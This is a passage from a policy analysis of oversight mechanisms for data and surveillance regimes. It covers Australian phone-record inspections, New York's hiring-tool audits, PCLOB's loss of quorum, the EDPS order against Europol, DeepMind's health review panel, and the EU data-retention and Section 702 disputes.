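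Sometimes the files did show what had happened. Police in New South Wales had obtained future phone records to investigate offenses against public order. In 24 authorizations the underlying offense carried only a fine. Access to such records requires an offense punishable by at least three years in prison, so the police had relied on the common-law crime of conspiracy to commit the offense. Anderson saw a "not insignificant risk" that a court would find they had used the powers unlawfully, and recommended that they stop. The police rejected the recommendation.

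They also rejected a recommendation that officers consider the effect on privacy before changing how often they "ping" a phone to locate it. Locating a phone every few minutes intrudes on privacy much more than locating it once a day, but the police read the law differently and had operational objections. Victoria Police, which had previously taken a similar position, accepted the same recommendation.

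The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, which oversees the New South Wales police, also disagreed with the ombudsman. It had renewed access to one set of records eight times in a row using its original reasons, and did not accept that each renewal needed a new justification.

The ombudsman can recommend, suggest or comment. In each of these disputes, Anderson's next step was to "continue to engage" at future inspections. Nobody can use an inspection's findings to fine the agency, cancel the authorization or suspend an officer's power to approve requests. The annual report goes to the minister and Parliament, who could change the law. The people whose records the police obtained are best placed to go to court, but they never find out that this happened.

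Regular inspection seems to improve compliance at many agencies. Formal recommendations about phone records fell from 20 in 2023–24 to ten in 2024–25, although suggestions, which are less serious, hardly changed, going from 48 to 46. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission went from five recommendations to none, and Tasmania Police from two to none.

All ten recommendations in 2024–25 went to four police forces. Six of the recommendations were left over from the year before, and New South Wales rejected three of the four new ones. Victoria Police had received recommendations on the same problem for six consecutive years. Its heaviest users of the power turned down few requests, which the inspectors took as a sign that nobody was checking requests properly. Queensland had repeated findings for seven years, although there were fewer after it accepted a recommendation in December 2024.

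One of Queensland's open items concerns a possible way around the limits on who can access phone records. The police keep these records in a database called QPRIME, which some outside agencies can open directly. The ombudsman had asked the police, one of the scheme's biggest users, to establish which agencies those were. The police had not finished doing so a decade after Parliament shortened the list of bodies with access.

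For comparison, the same report also covers stored messages, such as texts and emails, which an agency can read only with a warrant from a judge or another outside authority. The police forces of New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland use these warrants most often, and the inspectors made no recommendations or suggestions to any of them on this subject. Outside approval probably accounts for some of the difference.

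Volume must also account for part of the difference. Agencies obtained 738 such warrants in 2023–24, while they authorize access to phone records hundreds of thousands of times a year, so each warrant can get far more attention. An outside approver doesn't guarantee a careful application either. When the Australian Federal Police began applying for orders to get messages from US companies, inspectors read 20 applications and found that 17 did not adequately explain why the police also wanted the related phone or account records.

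### New York's hiring tools

New York City has applied outside audits directly to AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The employer or the software vendor pays for the audit, but the auditor must not have helped build or use the tool.

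City rules require the auditor to calculate the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divide it by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool.

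The city therefore designed the test itself, a job the FTC had left to Facebook, but it let employers decide whether they had to take it. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a résumé can conclude that the law does not apply, without having to tell anyone.

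For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. The researchers could not say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit may have no tool, a tool it considers exempt, or a tool it is using illegally. They called this "null compliance".

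Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a poor result also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt. The published audits therefore cannot be treated as a representative sample of the tools in use, and they are weak evidence of how biased hiring software is in general.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller examined how New York City was enforcing its law on automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 for each violation, but it mostly waited for complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools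 to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

A low number of complaints does not necessarily mean few violations, because an applicant who receives no notice has no way of knowing that software scored the application. The investigators had found notices at only 13 of the 391 employers.

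## Oversight boards: powers, members and what happened when they objected

The auditors and inspectors who found fault with Facebook, Aadhaar's partners and the New South Wales police could only recommend changes or pass their findings to someone else. An oversight board may have more power, depending on its charter. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) and a panel at the AI company DeepMind could only publish their objections. The EU's data protection supervisor could order a police agency to delete data, and a British office can refuse individual police requests for phone records.

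### What a board is made of

Whoever appoints a board's members will tend to choose people who share their outlook, and whoever can remove members can punish them for objecting. A board also needs money and access to the operator's records. Members who see only what the operator shows them will miss the uses it does not want to discuss.

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a board can act. The rule stops one or two people from speaking for the whole board, but it also lets anyone who can empty enough seats stop the board's work. Of the four bodies, this has mattered only for PCLOB. Finally, a board may advise the operator or make decisions the operator has to follow.

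| | PCLOB (US) | European Data Protection Supervisor | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Office for Communications Data Authorisations (UK) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | President, with Senate consent | European Parliament and EU governments | The company | Prime minister appoints the senior judge in charge; officials decide requests |
| Removal | President, unless the courts rule otherwise | EU Court of Justice, for misconduct or unfitness | The company | For the judge, a vote of both houses of Parliament, with a few exceptions |
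| Money | Congress | Its own section of the EU budget | The company | Home Office |
| Access | Executive branch records, except on covert action | The EU body's data and premises | What the company agreed to show | The request and the reasons given for it |
| Power | Advises | Can order deletion or ban a use | Advised | Approves or refuses each request |

### The end of bulk phone-record collection

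Congress created PCLOB in 2004 after the 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties as the government took on new powers against terrorism. The first version was inside the White House, and the president could remove its members at will. In 2007 the administration made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest.

*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how Congress then rebuilt the board as an independent agency. All five members now needed Senate confirmation and served six-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. Congress deleted the provision that members served at the president's pleasure but added no rule on removal. It again declined to let the board issue its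 own subpoenas.

The rebuilt board has very good access to government records. Its statute, PCLOB's *42 USC 2000ee* (2024), lets members see classified files and requires agency heads to supply whatever the board decides it needs. A majority of members must ask the attorney general for a subpoena to get records from anyone outside the executive branch. The board must also regularly list every proposal that went ahead against its advice, so Congress evidently expected agencies to ignore some of that advice.

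The seats stayed empty from January 2008 until August 2012. The first full-time chairman, David Medine, started work in late May 2013, about a week before The Guardian published the first document leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA. That document, a secret court order, required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA metadata on its customers' calls every day. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. The secret surveillance court had been approving the collection on that basis since 2006.

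Senators asked the board to investigate, and in January 2014 it concluded, by three votes to two, that the program had no adequate legal basis and should end. The majority gave four main reasons for thinking that Section 215 did not fit:

- The records had no link to any specific FBI investigation when the government collected them.
- Calling everyone's records relevant emptied the word of meaning.
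- The law did not let the government order companies to hand over new records daily as customers made calls.
- The law let the FBI obtain records, but they went to the NSA.

The majority also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The two dissenters argued that judges and two administrations had accepted the legal theory in good faith, and that strict controls on searching the records kept the harm to privacy small.

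The vote did not stop the program, which ran for another 22 months. Snowden's leak is the event most likely to have started its end. While the program was secret, customers could not show that it affected them, so they could not get far in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued within days of the leak. In December 2013 a panel of advisers appointed by President Barack Obama recommended that the government stop holding the records. Obama announced a change of course six days before the board published its report, although its members had already briefed him on their conclusions.

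In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The district court's *LeBlanc* opinion cites the ruling as an example of judges agreeing with the board's reading of the law. But the appeals court left the program running because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating its future. Members of Congress who wanted to keep the rest of the law needed a deal, and the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 banned bulk collection after a six-month transition.

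The program would probably have ended without the board's report, given the leak, the lawsuit and the expiry date. It would have been much less likely to end without the leak, since the board had no members for most of the program's life. The board contributed a public legal argument by people who had read the classified files, and a finding on usefulness that made the program difficult to defend. Judges have continued to use its work. According to the District Court, one appeals court drew its account of Section 702, the foreign intelligence program whose data the FBI searches for Americans' messages, largely from a board report.

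### How the board lost its quorum

On January 21, 2025, the White House emailed PCLOB's three Democratic members, telling them to resign within two days or lose their positions. The emails gave no reason. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had first joined the board as Trump nominees. Neither resigned. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of his removal order, a White House official replied that the email itself "serves as the Presidential action."

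The removals left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member of a board that needs three for a quorum. The Democrats had been working on a report about facial recognition in aviation security and another about Section 702, which would expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton accepted that the statute does not explicitly limit removal but found, from the board's structure and function, that Congress had intended a limit. Walton ordered the board to treat both men as members whom the president could remove only for cause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

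That order lasted just under six weeks before the D.C. Circuit suspended it on July 1, during the government's appeal, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three judges reasoned that Congress must speak very clearly to limit the president's power to remove officials, and that courts infer a limit only for bodies that decide cases, whereas PCLOB analyzes and advises. They added that voters control the executive branch through the president, so a court harms the public when it wrongly protects an official from removal.

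LeBlanc and Felten had also argued that removing them would leave the board without a quorum. The appeals court noted that the Supreme Court had temporarily let removals at other agencies stand despite similar arguments. Members of Congress also argued, in a passage published by Senator Wyden's office (2025), that a president who can remove members at will can keep doing so until too few remain for the board to perform its main duties. The objection is strong because Congress required a party balance and a quorum so that no single faction could control the board, and removal at will lets the president defeat both requirements.

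In October 2025, the appeals court put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). Rebecca Slaughter was an FTC commissioner, and the FTC's statute explicitly protected her from removal, unlike PCLOB's. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not stop the president from removing FTC commissioners at will. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that independent agencies had relied on.

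The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority based its ruling on the FTC's executive power. The FTC writes binding regulations, decides claims and sues companies. PCLOB does none of this and only gives advice, so Congress may still be free to protect its members from removal. But that helps LeBlanc only if Congress did protect them, and the D.C. Circuit treated the board's advisory role as evidence that it did not. A charter drafted today could make the protection explicit by stating the grounds for removal, though the courts might not uphold them.

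*Slaughter* also affects privacy audits. The FTC's commissioners decide whether to act on a critical assessment of Meta, and the president can now remove them for any reason. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a quorum at more agencies, so that the Senate could hold up an agency's work by refusing to confirm nominees. That could restrain an agency that exercises power over the public. But a quorum rule for a watchdog weakens the restraint on the agencies it oversees, because they carry on as usual when it cannot meet.

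In November 2026 the D.C. Circuit returned to the subject with a hearing on removals at two small government boards, which Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. PCLOB was very probably one of them, since James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, had urged the court four days earlier to rule for PCLOB's members.

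A victory would come too late to return Felten to the board, because he could have served only until January 29, 2026, even without the removal. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, but he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum unless the Senate confirmed someone else.

### A report nobody voted on

The board's remaining staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on April 2, before Congress's deadline, although the removed members had told the court that this was highly unlikely without them. The full board had approved the project in December 2024, and a policy it adopted in October 2024 allowed staff to publish reports without a quorum. According to a footnote, no board with a quorum voted on the report.

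The staff concluded that the program was among the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working. They reported that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the main intelligence summary for the White House, used Section 702 information in 2025, up from 59% the year before. They also worried that the sharp fall in FBI searches for Americans might mean nervous agents were missing threats.

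Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who did not accept the report as the board's work. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". A spokesperson replied that the board was producing professional staff reports under rules that a full board had adopted.

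The report is better than those descriptions suggest. It discloses that FBI searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and it says the FBI's systems need improvement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a favorable review, credits it with explaining the FBI's filter tool. The bureau now treats use of that tool as a series of separate searches when recording and restricting it. Much of the report's optimism about compliance matches what the Justice Department's inspector general and the surveillance court had said in 2025.

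But a full board would have had to debate what those facts meant. When the board reported on the same program in 2023, three members recommended that a court approve FBI searches for Americans, while Williams and another Republican disagreed, so readers could compare the two positions. In 2026 the staff limited themselves to what had changed since 2023, and there was no second member to object to the emphasis or ask for a wider inquiry.

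This mattered more than usual because the surveillance court had issued a secret opinion, reportedly critical of filter tools, in March 2026, 16 days before the staff published their report. The public report's summary cites the court's milder opinion of March 2025, though a classified version sent to Congress may contain more. By October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, was accusing the administration of breaking the law to keep the new opinion from the public. PCLOB's members have the clearances to read such rulings and a legal duty to inform the public as far as secrecy rules allow, so a board with a quorum would have been well placed to press for the opinion's release.

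### Europol and the deletion order

The European Data Protection Supervisor, one official with a staff, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Unlike PCLOB, the supervisor can order an EU agency to erase data or stop using it. Only the Court of Justice can remove the supervisor from office.

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyzes data that national police forces send to it. Its founding regulation allowed it to process information about certain categories of people, including suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. As investigators began seizing whole servers and phone networks, the forces sent larger and larger datasets. Europol could not tell which category most of the people in them belonged to, and some had no connection with crime.

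The supervisor's office opened an inquiry in April 2019. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who became supervisor that December, formally admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol did not set a firm time limit for sorting the data, and in January 2022 Wiewiórowski notified it of a binding order. The order gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and required it to erase anything it had not categorized by then. Europol had a year to deal with the datasets it already held.

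Europol objected that the data came from member states and that police investigations often last longer than six months. The second point was reasonable for complex cases, in which a phone number may mean nothing until another country seizes a matching device two years later. But it was an argument for a longer limit, which was a matter for legislators. They were already working on a new Europol regulation, which the European Commission had proposed in December 2020, less than three months after the admonishment.

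The European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed on the text on February 1, 2022, four weeks after the order. The amended regulation took effect on June 28, about six months before the supervisor's deadline for the data Europol already held. It gave Europol 18 months to sort a dataset, extendable to a maximum of three years, and allowed it to use uncategorized data to support particular criminal investigations. Transitional clauses extended the new rules to that older data under certain conditions, such as a request from the country that had supplied it.

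Wiewiórowski asked the EU's General Court to annul the transitional clauses, arguing that legislators had retroactively undone a supervisory decision and damaged his office's independence. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible, without deciding whether legislators may do this. The supervisor appealed.

Europol's supervisor had the first three of the four links in a binding safeguard, since Wiewiórowski saw the use, had standing to judge it and could order deletion. But the enforcement did not survive a change in the law. The order still had an effect that advice might not have had, because legislators had to permit the practice openly, with time limits and conditions, where Europol had previously just carried on. By Koops's test this was closer to ordinary policy change than to function creep, though that may not reassure the people in the datasets, most of whom do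 not know they are there.

### Reviewers chosen by the company

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health unit in early 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. To build and run it, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients, far more than would ever have the condition.

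In July 2016 DeepMind named a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert. The reviewers could question staff, see documents and hire outside experts at the company's expense, and they published an annual report. Few private companies had allowed anything similar. DeepMind did not have to follow the reviewers' advice or keep the panel.

The UK's data protection regulator, not the panel, settled the dispute over the Royal Free data. It ruled in July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the law, partly because patients would not have expected their records to be used this way. The regulator could act against the trust because the trust was legally responsible for the data. The panel's first report, published the same week, called the original agreement unclear.

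In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked how far the health unit could remain independent of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and urged the unit to be open about its business model. DeepMind had promised from the start that it would never link patient data to Google accounts or services.

Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would end. The company said that a panel designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global one. It also said, correctly, that the hospitals still controlled their data and that nothing would move without their agreement, which gave patients some protection. Hospitals could refuse to transfer their contracts, but the reviewers had no say in the reorganization or the panel's closure.

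The panel ended when the unit that had created it disappeared, just when someone outside Google would have been most useful in checking that the old promise still held. There is no evidence that DeepMind closed the panel to punish it for the report. A contract between the panel and the hospitals, giving the reviewers a fixed term and requiring their consent before the data changed hands, would have been more durable.

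### Approval before access in Britain

PCLOB, the European supervisor and DeepMind's reviewers all objected to systems that were already running. Britain's Office for Communications Data Authorisations, which began work in 2019, rules on police requests for phone and internet metadata before the police see any of it. British police previously approved these requests themselves, as Australian police still do. The government created the office after court rulings required independent approval.

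An officer who wants a suspect's call records writes an application explaining the crime, the data needed and why the intrusion is proportionate. A specialist in the police force checks it before it goes to an official in the office who has no part in the investigation. That official can approve the request, refuse it or return it for more work. The phone company hands over the records only after the request is approved. After a refusal, the force can drop the request, rewrite it or ask the office to review the decision.

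The police therefore cannot just reject an objection, as the New South Wales force rejected the ombudsman's recommendations. They also do not need to receive the records first and argue afterward about whether the file contains a good enough reason.

Outright refusals are rare, and officials return requests more often than they refuse them. Refusals may be rare because officers have learned to ask only for what they can justify, or because busy officials approve almost anything that is properly filled in. Return rates help a little in telling these apart, because a returned request shows that somebody read it, but a force can often fix the wording without changing what it asks for. A better check would be to have a second official decide a sample of requests again without knowing the first result, then publish how often the two disagreed. The office handles so many requests that even a small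 sample would be informative.

Access does not always need independent approval. In urgent cases, a senior police officer can authorize access for up to three days. The intelligence agencies can approve their own requests on national security grounds, though the High Court ruled in 2022 that they need independent approval when investigating crime.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also closed the kind of loophole that section 280 left open in Australia. It stopped public bodies from getting communications data from phone companies through their general powers to demand documents. In 2024 Parliament partly reopened this route for bodies with regulatory or supervisory functions, as long as they were not pursuing a criminal case. The office has no say over requests made this way, because Parliament has moved them outside its remit.

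## Courts and expiry dates as limits on data regimes

Police in New South Wales could reject the ombudsman's recommendations, and DeepMind could close its panel of reviewers, but an operator has fewer options when a court annuls the law behind its data system or when that law expires. Both limits are last resorts. A court acts only when somebody brings a case, often years after the system came into use, and an expiry date matters only if the legislature does not extend the law.

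European governments have lost many court cases over telecom data retention, and in June 2026 the US Congress let its main foreign-surveillance law expire. Much of the data collection continued in both places.

### The annulled directive

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 made companies keep everyone's phone and internet metadata. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged it in a Dublin court that August, and more than 11,000 people later joined a case in Austria. The EU's Court of Justice decided the two cases together in *Digital Rights Ireland* on April 8, 2014.

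The Court accepted that governments could use metadata to fight serious crime, but it annulled the directive because the rules went further than that aim required. They covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime. They did not require police to get approval from a court or independent body before accessing the data, and they set no objective limit on who could see it.

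The judgment did not annul the national laws implementing the directive, but courts in Austria, Slovenia, Romania and the Netherlands struck down their countries' laws within a year. None of the four has a general retention duty for criminal investigations today, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), a European Parliament research service briefing. Police there rely on records that companies keep for business, or on orders to preserve particular data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* that the vast majority of states ignored the Court and kept illegal laws. These four countries have been exceptions for more than a decade.

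Sweden and Britain fit the complaint better. The day after the judgment, the phone company Tele2 told Sweden's telecom regulator that it would stop retaining data and erase what it had. The regulator ordered it to resume. In July 2014 the British Parliament took four days to pass an emergency retention law, which was set to expire at the end of 2016.

### Tele2 and Watson

Tele2 challenged the Swedish order, and two British members of parliament, Tom Watson and David Davis, challenged the emergency law. On December 21, 2016, the Court of Justice ruled in both cases that EU law forbids "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic data (records of who contacted whom and when) and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. States could still make companies keep data on particular people, places or periods with some link to serious crime. Except in emergencies, police needed approval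 from a court or independent body before they saw the data.

When the ruling came, the British law was ten days from expiring. Parliament had already replaced it with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which also lets ministers order companies to keep everyone's metadata for up to a year. The expiry date had led to a second, much longer debate in Parliament, but Parliament kept the power intact. After the ruling, the government limited the use of this data to serious crime and set up the office that now approves police requests, but it kept general retention.

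Italy instead extended retention for terrorism and organized crime cases to six years, less than a year after the ruling. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that Italy's highest criminal court has repeatedly found this proportionate, because the law limits how long companies store the data and judges control access to it. In other states, some authorities have called their systems "targeted" merely because the systems have a time limit.

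The Italian reasoning differs from that of the Court of Justice, which treats storing data and looking at it as separate intrusions, so that good rules on access cannot make up for storing too much. Many governments would rather restrict access than storage, because police cannot know in advance whose records they will need. That is a reasonable point, but restricting only access leaves the whole population's records in storage, where later governments can change the rules on who sees them.

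### The exceptions of 2020 and 2024

In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided on October 6, 2020, the Court of Justice considered French and Belgian laws and set out a scale of exceptions. On April 30, 2024, in another case with the same name, it extended the scale for IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

| Reason for keeping data | What a state may make companies keep |
| --- | --- |
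| A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited but renewable period, if a court or independent body can review the order |
| Serious crime | Traffic and location data on particular people, places or periods, and everyone's IP addresses for a limited period |
| Any crime | Customers' basic identity details and, since 2024, everyone's IP addresses if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |

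Authorities may use stored data only for the purpose that justified keeping it or for a more important one. A state that stores everyone's location data because of a terrorist threat should therefore not use it to solve a robbery.

France relies on the national security exception. Its public prosecutor has affirmed a continuous threat since 1994, so companies have to keep everyone's data almost permanently. The legal scholar L. M. Landerer, cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, says France is "creatively exploiting" the exception, although the country's highest administrative and criminal courts accepted the arrangement. French investigators can also order a company to preserve a suspect's records for a criminal case, and this appears to cover records that the company holds only for national security. If so, data kept for national security (the table's top row) can be used in criminal cases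 (the middle row).

Ireland came closer to what the Court required. Companies there have to keep everyone's phone and internet metadata only if the High Court orders it on national security grounds, and for 12 months at most.

Belgium has had three data retention laws. Its Constitutional Court annulled the first in 2015 and several provisions of the second in 2021. Parliament passed the third in 2022, and five lawsuits challenged it. On September 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, concluded that the 2022 law also breaks EU law. It allows companies to keep a very broad set of data without separating the categories, and in some circumstances to decide what to keep and for how long. The Court's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) notes that the opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

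Szpunar's reasoning could still help governments that want general retention. It builds on the 2024 ruling about a French agency that traces people who share copyrighted files. The Court held that storing everyone's IP addresses is not necessarily a serious intrusion if a "watertight" separation from other data prevents anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives. France could then use the addresses against ordinary offenses. Szpunar would apply the same reasoning to all traffic and location data.

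If the judges agree, the 2016 ban will largely become a rule about how companies build their databases. Someone would then have to inspect those databases to check whether the separation is real. An audit that relied on companies' descriptions of their own systems, as the early reviews of Facebook did, would not be enough.

### New EU plans

The 2024 ruling has already changed national plans. Germany has had no mandatory retention in force since 2010, but its cabinet has adopted a bill that would make internet providers store IP addresses for three months. According to heise online's *Data Retention*, the European Commission and most member states think the ruling makes data retention in general possible again. In *Reworking data protection and data retention*, Ehmann (2026) disagrees on behalf of the German internet industry, arguing that the Court only specified the conditions for access.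 The EU's data protection authorities take a middle position, saying that the Court's reasoning covers IP addresses but cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data.

In a survey by the Danish presidency of the EU Council, all 15 states that replied judged targeted retention insufficient. Most governments favor keeping data for about a year, with a minimum of six months. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025) reports that they also want retention to cover messaging apps, cloud storage and VPN services. The 2006 directive covered much less of what people now do online.

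The Commission intended to finish its assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the middle of the year. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the assessment was still unpublished and that the prospects for a law had become less certain, because at least one influential government had reservations. EDRi and other groups want the Commission to instead sue states that break the existing rulings, as the European Parliament asked it to do in 2020.

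### Section 702 expires, and collection continues

Section 702 is a US program that collects foreigners' messages, which the FBI also searches for information about Americans. Congress included an expiry date when it passed the law in 2008, and a 2024 renewal moved that date to April 20, 2026.

That April, House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Congress instead extended the law to April 30. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). The Senate rejected the bill the next day. It combined modest reforms with an unrelated permanent ban on a central bank digital currency, according to Fox News' *Congress extends controversial spy law for 45 days*. Both chambers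 then agreed to extend the law again, to June 12.

Talks on a longer deal collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. On June 11 the House refused to extend Section 702 to July 2, and it expired the next day, for the first time since 2008. Trump then said he would not back a renewal unless Congress also passed an election bill (Viviani 2026, *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*). Anyone whose vote or signature was needed could use the deadline to make demands, including ones unrelated to privacy.

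Congress had still not restored the law in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), but collection had continued. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify each year how the agencies will choose targets and handle their messages. If the surveillance court approves the certification, the government can direct companies to hand over data for up to a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the 2008 act, orders and directives in force when the law expires remain valid until their own end dates. The court approved the latest certification on March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027, whether or not Congress restores the law.

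The government decides when to apply for a certification, so it can start a new one-year certification shortly before the law expires. It obtained the latest approval 34 days before the original April deadline, and the 2024 approval about two weeks before that year's deadline. Members of Congress were arguing over a date in April or June, but the date that affected collection was 11 months after the first deadline and nine months after the last.

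Companies cannot easily use the gap to refuse. In 2008 Yahoo resisted an order under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired. The surveillance court held that it could still enforce the order, and the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. The court can still hold a company in contempt.

Both sides in Congress had reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger of a lapse. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, was more measured in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, saying that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director warned Congress that delay would endanger lives.

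The warning will carry more weight as March approaches. Without a new law, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025 and could not plausibly do this for more than a small fraction. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could let the agencies get around the expiry date, although the courts might not accept it for data from American companies.

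### What past renewals produced

The expiry date has forced Congress to vote on Section 702 every few years, with uneven results. In 2012 Congress renewed the law for five years without changes. In January 2018 it renewed the law for six years and required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches for Americans in ordinary criminal cases. As of 2023, the FBI had never obtained such an order.

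The 2024 renewal had more effect. Congress tightened the FBI's search and approval rules and shortened the time until the next renewal to two years. The FBI had already adopted many of the approval rules itself, so the main gain was that its next director could not simply drop them. But a renewal reopens the whole law to supporters of surveillance too, and the same act widened the range of businesses that the government can compel to help.

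A sunset clause can also end the safeguards along with the power. The limits on FBI searches were in the part of the law that expired in June. They still apply while the March 2026 certification runs, but it is less clear how far they will protect messages already in storage after that.

The next vote could bring larger concessions. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants a renewal before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports his warning that a later renewal would be "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, who wants the government to get warrants before searching the collected data for Americans, said real reform had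 never felt so close. Letting the date pass therefore strengthened the reformers' position, even though it did not interrupt collection.

### When voters' representatives bring a power back

Privacy groups often call it evasion when a government resumes a practice after a court ruling against it. Governments answer that revising the law is the legislature's job. A proportionality judgment weighs an intrusion against its benefits, and both can change. In a Council of the EU paper on data retention, some member states argue for reassessing that balance as technology and crime develop. Slovakia has complained that the current rules put privacy ahead of the rights of crime victims.

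Governments also have some new evidence for retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 member states between 2000 and 2019, which found that crime fell after a state introduced retention. The effect took at least a year to appear and seemed to come from deterrence. But this is a single study, policing and crime changed in many other ways over the period, and the earlier German study found no loss when retention ended. Still, if other researchers confirm the result, it would be odd to forbid elected politicians to act on it.

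The Court of Justice annulled the 2006 Data Retention Directive because it conflicted with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which an ordinary majority cannot change. Legislators can pass a new law that meets the Court's objections, but they cannot use their majority to pass the old one again. In 2023 a French Senate committee examined the claim that the judges didn't understand police work. It doubted this, since about 20 governments had explained their practical needs to the Court in its most important retention cases.

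Belgium's record looks like legitimate revision, even if its third law fails, because its parliament voted each time and people could sue. France's annual reliance on a terrorist threat is harder to defend as legitimate revision, because officials make the finding and parliament does not vote to renew it. The Indian government's response to the Aadhaar judgment had elements of both, since Parliament passed an act and later rules let ministries add new uses.

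In the US, restoring Section 702 by vote would not evade its expiry date, which exists to prompt a vote. The dispute is over how to hold that vote. Supporters hope to add the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 25 groups objected that this would deny the program a proper debate. Their objection has force because the House tied on a warrant requirement in 2024, and members voting on the entire defense bill would not really be deciding that question.

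### Delay, deletion and return

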